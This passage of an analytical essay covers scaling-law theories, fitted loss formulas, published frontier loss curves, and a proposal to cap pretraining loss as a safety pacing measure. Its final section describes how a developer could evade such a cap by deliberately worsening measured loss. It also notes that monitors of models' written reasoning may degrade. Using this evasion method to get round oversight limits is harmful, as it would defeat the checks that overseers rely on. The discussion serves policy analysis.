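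For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), from the same group, reports that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Most layers make similar small corrections, and the paper proposes that their errors average out, since averaging independent errors from twice as many layers halves the squared error. It acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern and does not explain why the layers behave alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks for the reason in attention.

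Liu and Gore combined the three mechanisms in one formula, where ℓ is the number of layers and each c is a coefficient:

L = E + c_t/t^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

The number of parameters N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. If width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both size terms shrink as N^(−1/3). The formula predicts an exponent of 1/3 for both parameters and data, close to the 0.35 and 0.37 of the corrected Chinchilla fit. None of the data-based theories matches both exponents as closely.

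The evidence for separate width and depth terms is weaker. Liu and Gore fitted two coefficients and an irreducible loss to only six Pythia models, with both exponents fixed at 1 in advance. They describe this result as less conclusive than the one for training time. The Chinchilla data cover more model shapes and agree with the formula, but the fit leaves out runs with too little training. They also used Farseer, a set of about 400 training runs, but width is exactly proportional to depth in those runs, so no fit can separate the two effects.

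### Whether the exponents are fixed

If Liu and Gore are right, changing the text should change the coefficients but not the exponents. Cagnetta's theory implies that the data exponent varies with the text, and its values of 0.14 to 0.19 are only about half of 1/3. Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much data with an exponent of 1/3 and about 76 times as much with an exponent of 0.16.

Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax is almost linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. They report that the early training of language models agrees with the lower values.

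In the attention study, Liu and colleagues raise an objection that could make the two stages unnecessary. They point out that Cagnetta's analysis, like Kaplan's in 2020, ignores the irreducible loss. The formula describes the reducible loss, but Cagnetta's team estimated both γ and the measured exponents from the total loss. If about half of the total is reducible, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.17. However, subtracting the irreducible loss would raise the predicted exponent as well as the measured one, and the two might no longer agree.

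Results from Barkeshli and colleagues pose problems for both sides. When they set the initial weights and learning rates differently and used longer passages and larger batches on the same web text, the parameter exponent fell from 0.50 to 0.35 and the data exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.51. They also refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and got data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that spread is probably noise, because the fits were sensitive to which points they included, but it still suggests that 1/3 is a typical value rather than a universal one.

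### Problems with the fitted formulas

All these exponents come from fitting a formula. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the standard one, the Chinchilla formula, lacks theoretical support and conflicts with results for some simple, exactly solvable models. In particular, nothing guarantees that the penalty for limited size depends only on N and the penalty for limited training only on D. When they instead fitted a small neural network to the Chinchilla data, its squared error on points left out of the fit was almost half that of the formula. But such a network provides no exponents to interpret.

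Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed where the Chinchilla formula goes wrong. Because it adds separate terms for N and D, it implies that extra data reduce the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the Farseer runs, extra data generally helped larger models more. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several percent at the extremes, where models had very little data for their size or a great deal. Videau's team proposed a formula with one more exponent, k:

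L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, and with k below 1, extra data help larger models more. In the team's own runs, the average error on models both larger and trained longer than any used in the fit fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. In the Farseer runs, the error on the same test fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, although the new formula was clearly better when only the model size or only the amount of data went beyond the fitted range.

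Liu and Gore's formula also adds separate terms, and they treat any interaction between them as a small correction. Videau and colleagues found an interaction throughout the Farseer data, which Liu and Gore had used to support their formula. If the interaction is real, the exponents depend partly on the formula. With plentiful data, for example, the parameter exponent in the new formula is a multiplied by k, so a alone can't be compared with the Chinchilla value or with 1/3. The choice of formula also affects how developers would divide compute between model size and training data. At the scale of frontier models, the recommended number of training tokens per parameter differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

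## What the laws can forecast in frontier models, and what follows for safety

Developers can use a scaling law without knowing why it works. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. People also cite scaling laws when they forecast how fast the best models' loss will fall from year to year and what those models will be able to do. A fitted law directly supports only forecasts of loss for larger models trained with the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, data mix and training method. The other forecasts also need assumptions about how recipes will change and how capabilities depend on loss.

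### Larger runs with the same recipe

Developers rely on this kind of forecast. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes a member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team who counted predictable test loss among the defining characteristics of the GPT line. The team measured test loss on OpenAI's internal code, which is not public and so could not have leaked into the training data.

A fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, because the theory behind it treats molecules as taking up no space. Scaling laws have no agreed theory of this kind. The Chinchilla formula and the one from Videau's team, for example, fit the same runs well but lead to very different recommendations for larger ones.

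The rival theories agree that a larger network can't fully make up for a shortage of text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.90, compared with Chinchilla's own 1.97. The theories differ on what a developer who has run out of text should do next. In the theories of Hutter and of Michaud's team, the missing knowledge is in patterns too rare to learn from the available text, so repeating that text should add little, while new text should help to the extent that it contains more of the rare patterns. In Liu and Gore's theory, the data exponent really reflects the number of training steps, so more passes through the same text could keep reducing the loss until the model starts to memorize. Experiments with repeated text might help decide between these theories.

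They also differ on what happens when the recipe changes. If only the coefficient changes, as Liu and Gore expect when developers change the text, a developer can measure the gain in small runs and assume that large runs will benefit equally. If the exponent changes, the gain grows or shrinks with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements to algorithms help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token performs as well as the old design would with 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations, and with 4 times the compute at 10^25. This would raise a compute exponent of 1/6 to about 0.185. A developer who tested the design only at the smaller scale might well discard it.

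### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders had little data on the loss of frontier models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. The main values, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of 40 percent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 percent.

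The fall was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models on its held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast depends heavily on which line is used, since going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

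This acceleration neither confirms nor refutes a scaling law, because the chart plots loss against date instead of parameters, data or compute. If a company kept one recipe and multiplied its compute by the same factor every year, its reducible loss would shrink by the same percentage every year, and the curve would slowly flatten. A sudden steepening means compute began to grow faster, the recipe improved, or the measurement changed. To test the law, outsiders would need the size, data and compute of several models that share a recipe.

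The jump may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements all at once and then used computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. The commenter offers this only as the hypothesis to beat. It fits the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

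Part of the shape could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The change matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose a model's penalties over a passage add up to 100. The loss is 1.0 if the passage is split into 100 tokens but 0.8 if it is split into 125, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised concerns that the chart's shape is an artifact and that newer models do well on code because developers now train them on more of it. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

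Anthropic responded with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows the loss of its models falling over time. Both companies' curves join models from different years, which may have been trained with different recipes, whereas Kaplan's 2020 law describes models trained with a fixed recipe. The curves are good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but weak evidence about the exponent of any particular law.

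### Predicting capabilities from loss

The OpenAI team member whom Lockwood quotes also said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". This link between loss and intelligence is separate from the scaling law and much less precise. For example, Pachocki's figures place a mathematical breakthrough at a loss of about 0.76, but only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

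One reason is that test scores depend on more than the probability of the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong option 0.35, so it answers incorrectly. A larger model raises the right option to 0.35. If the wrong option has fallen to 0.30, the larger model answers correctly, but if it has risen to 0.40, the larger model still fails, although its loss on the right answer has improved by the same amount either way. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified this problem in 2024 and argued that predicting a score requires predicting how probability moves among particular wrong answers as well as how much goes to the right one.

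Researchers have since fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting loss first. That can work when the models share a training recipe and the smaller ones already make some progress on the benchmark. It doesn't help much with a capability that nobody has thought to test. The training data also affect the result. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training data match the benchmark's more closely. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ on a test because one was trained on more text like it.

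Reinforcement learning has created a much larger gap between loss and capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

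The same thing happened across the industry. In Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came around when companies turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for most of that period, so a forecast of capabilities from that loss alone would have predicted very little progress in 2024 and 2025.

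Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress takes place without any change in loss. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model underlying each one, adjusting for differences in how they split text. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and its release date:

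score = constant − p × loss + q × date

The fit accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores and put q at 6.9 points a year. If two models had the same loss but were released a year apart, the newer one would score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that progress came from something other than lower loss, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent. The figure hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which suggests that Ord's worry about code matters little, at least for open models. But with only 19 models, the release date stands in for every other difference between old and new ones, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

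Loss is therefore informative about capabilities, but forecasting them requires a second input that no pretraining scaling law provides. Amodei said in 2023 that he could not have predicted when particular abilities would arrive, and his remark still holds.

### Marcus's objection and Amodei's forecast

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about deep learning, has argued that a regularity nobody can explain may stop holding. In November 2024, Microsoft's chief executive announced that a new scaling law was emerging for the computing a model uses while it answers. Marcus replied in *a new ai scaling law shell game* that the new laws, like the old one, were "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and would eventually run out. He added that "scaling" had once meant predicting almost exactly how well a model would do from its data and compute, but now meant only that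 models would probably get better by some unknown amount.

Marcus is right about the logic, and Amodei and his coauthors had already conceded the point in their 2020 paper. His second complaint is also fair. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have greatly improved models, but nobody has published a law that forecasts the resulting capabilities as accurately as the Chinchilla formula forecasts loss.

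Marcus's own forecasts have done badly. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) recounts in *AI指數級成長？* that Marcus suggested in 2022 that deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns, citing studies in which GPT-3 had trouble with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Models have since become far better at reasoning. Marcus was more accurate in 2024, when he wrote that the newest large models were falling short of what the laws predicted, because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. But the flattening was temporary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, and the steep fall in loss in 2026 supports him.

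Amodei (2026) makes the opposite use of the scaling laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June. He writes that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power grows, and that over a decade of evidence supports them. If they hold for only another year or two, he expects what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He uses this forecast to argue that governments should require testing of frontier models and be able to block their release.

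The source he links for the laws is the 2020 paper he co-wrote with Kaplan, which makes a much narrower claim. Under its compute law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and the paper has no formula for general cognitive capabilities. The evidence for Amodei's forecast is the steady rise in capabilities that larger models, better algorithms and reinforcement learning have produced together. That trend is strong, and extending it by a year or two is a modest step. But the forecast is still an extrapolation from history, and the precision of the loss curves doesn't make it more certain. The trend's pace can change within a few months, as shown by the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024.

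### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down. He expects those monitors, and other current ways of checking a model's behaviour, to get worse. He also expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. One advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that it also covers progress from better pretraining algorithms.

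*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: comparing companies, connecting loss to evaluations that anyone can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and dealing with the unknown floor on loss. A theory of scaling would help with some of these but not others.

A theory of scaling laws would help most in estimating the floor, or irreducible loss. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so nobody knows how far the loss can fall below 0.76. Suppose the reducible loss falls with compute to the power −1/6, as the Chinchilla fits suggest for general text. If the floor is 0.4, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 with the same recipe takes 3.7 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes 32 times as much. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart from the curve alone,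 because a higher floor with a larger exponent can fit almost as well as a lower floor with a smaller one. If a theory fixed the exponent in advance, as Liu and Gore's aims to do, the same measurements would locate the floor much more precisely.

Connecting loss to particular dangers would take a different kind of theory. The quantization theory has the right form, because it breaks the loss into separate skills. With a list of the skills and their frequencies, developers could in principle work out which skills a model with a given loss would have. No such list exists, and Michaud's team could recover only rough groupings from a very small model.

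Comparing companies' models doesn't require a theory of why scaling laws work. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit on loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily.

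Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, and a complete theory of pretraining would not solve it. If Ivanov's estimate applies to closed models, a freeze on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and it could have a smaller effect because companies would move researchers and compute to the methods still allowed. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary of Kaplan's post, a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

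A company could also cheat by deliberately making its model's loss worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could do almost everything an ordinary model can. A less obvious version would be enough to evade a limit. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model assigns each of these a probability of e^(−100), its average loss rises by about 0.1, more than the distance from 0.76 to Pachocki's range. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably catch this. They would have a harder time with a company that changed its training objective for legitimate reasons and got a worse loss as a side effect.

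The objection Larsen and colleagues stress most is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit kept them from using them. Someone could steal or leak the stored-up improvements, and a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to lapse, could catch up very quickly. They would therefore like the agreement to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. Even without that, they judge that Pachocki's proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They think safety and security measures are already inadequate for existing models, so a limit would be worth having wherever it fell on the curve, even if nobody knows the floor or which capabilities lie at 0.69.
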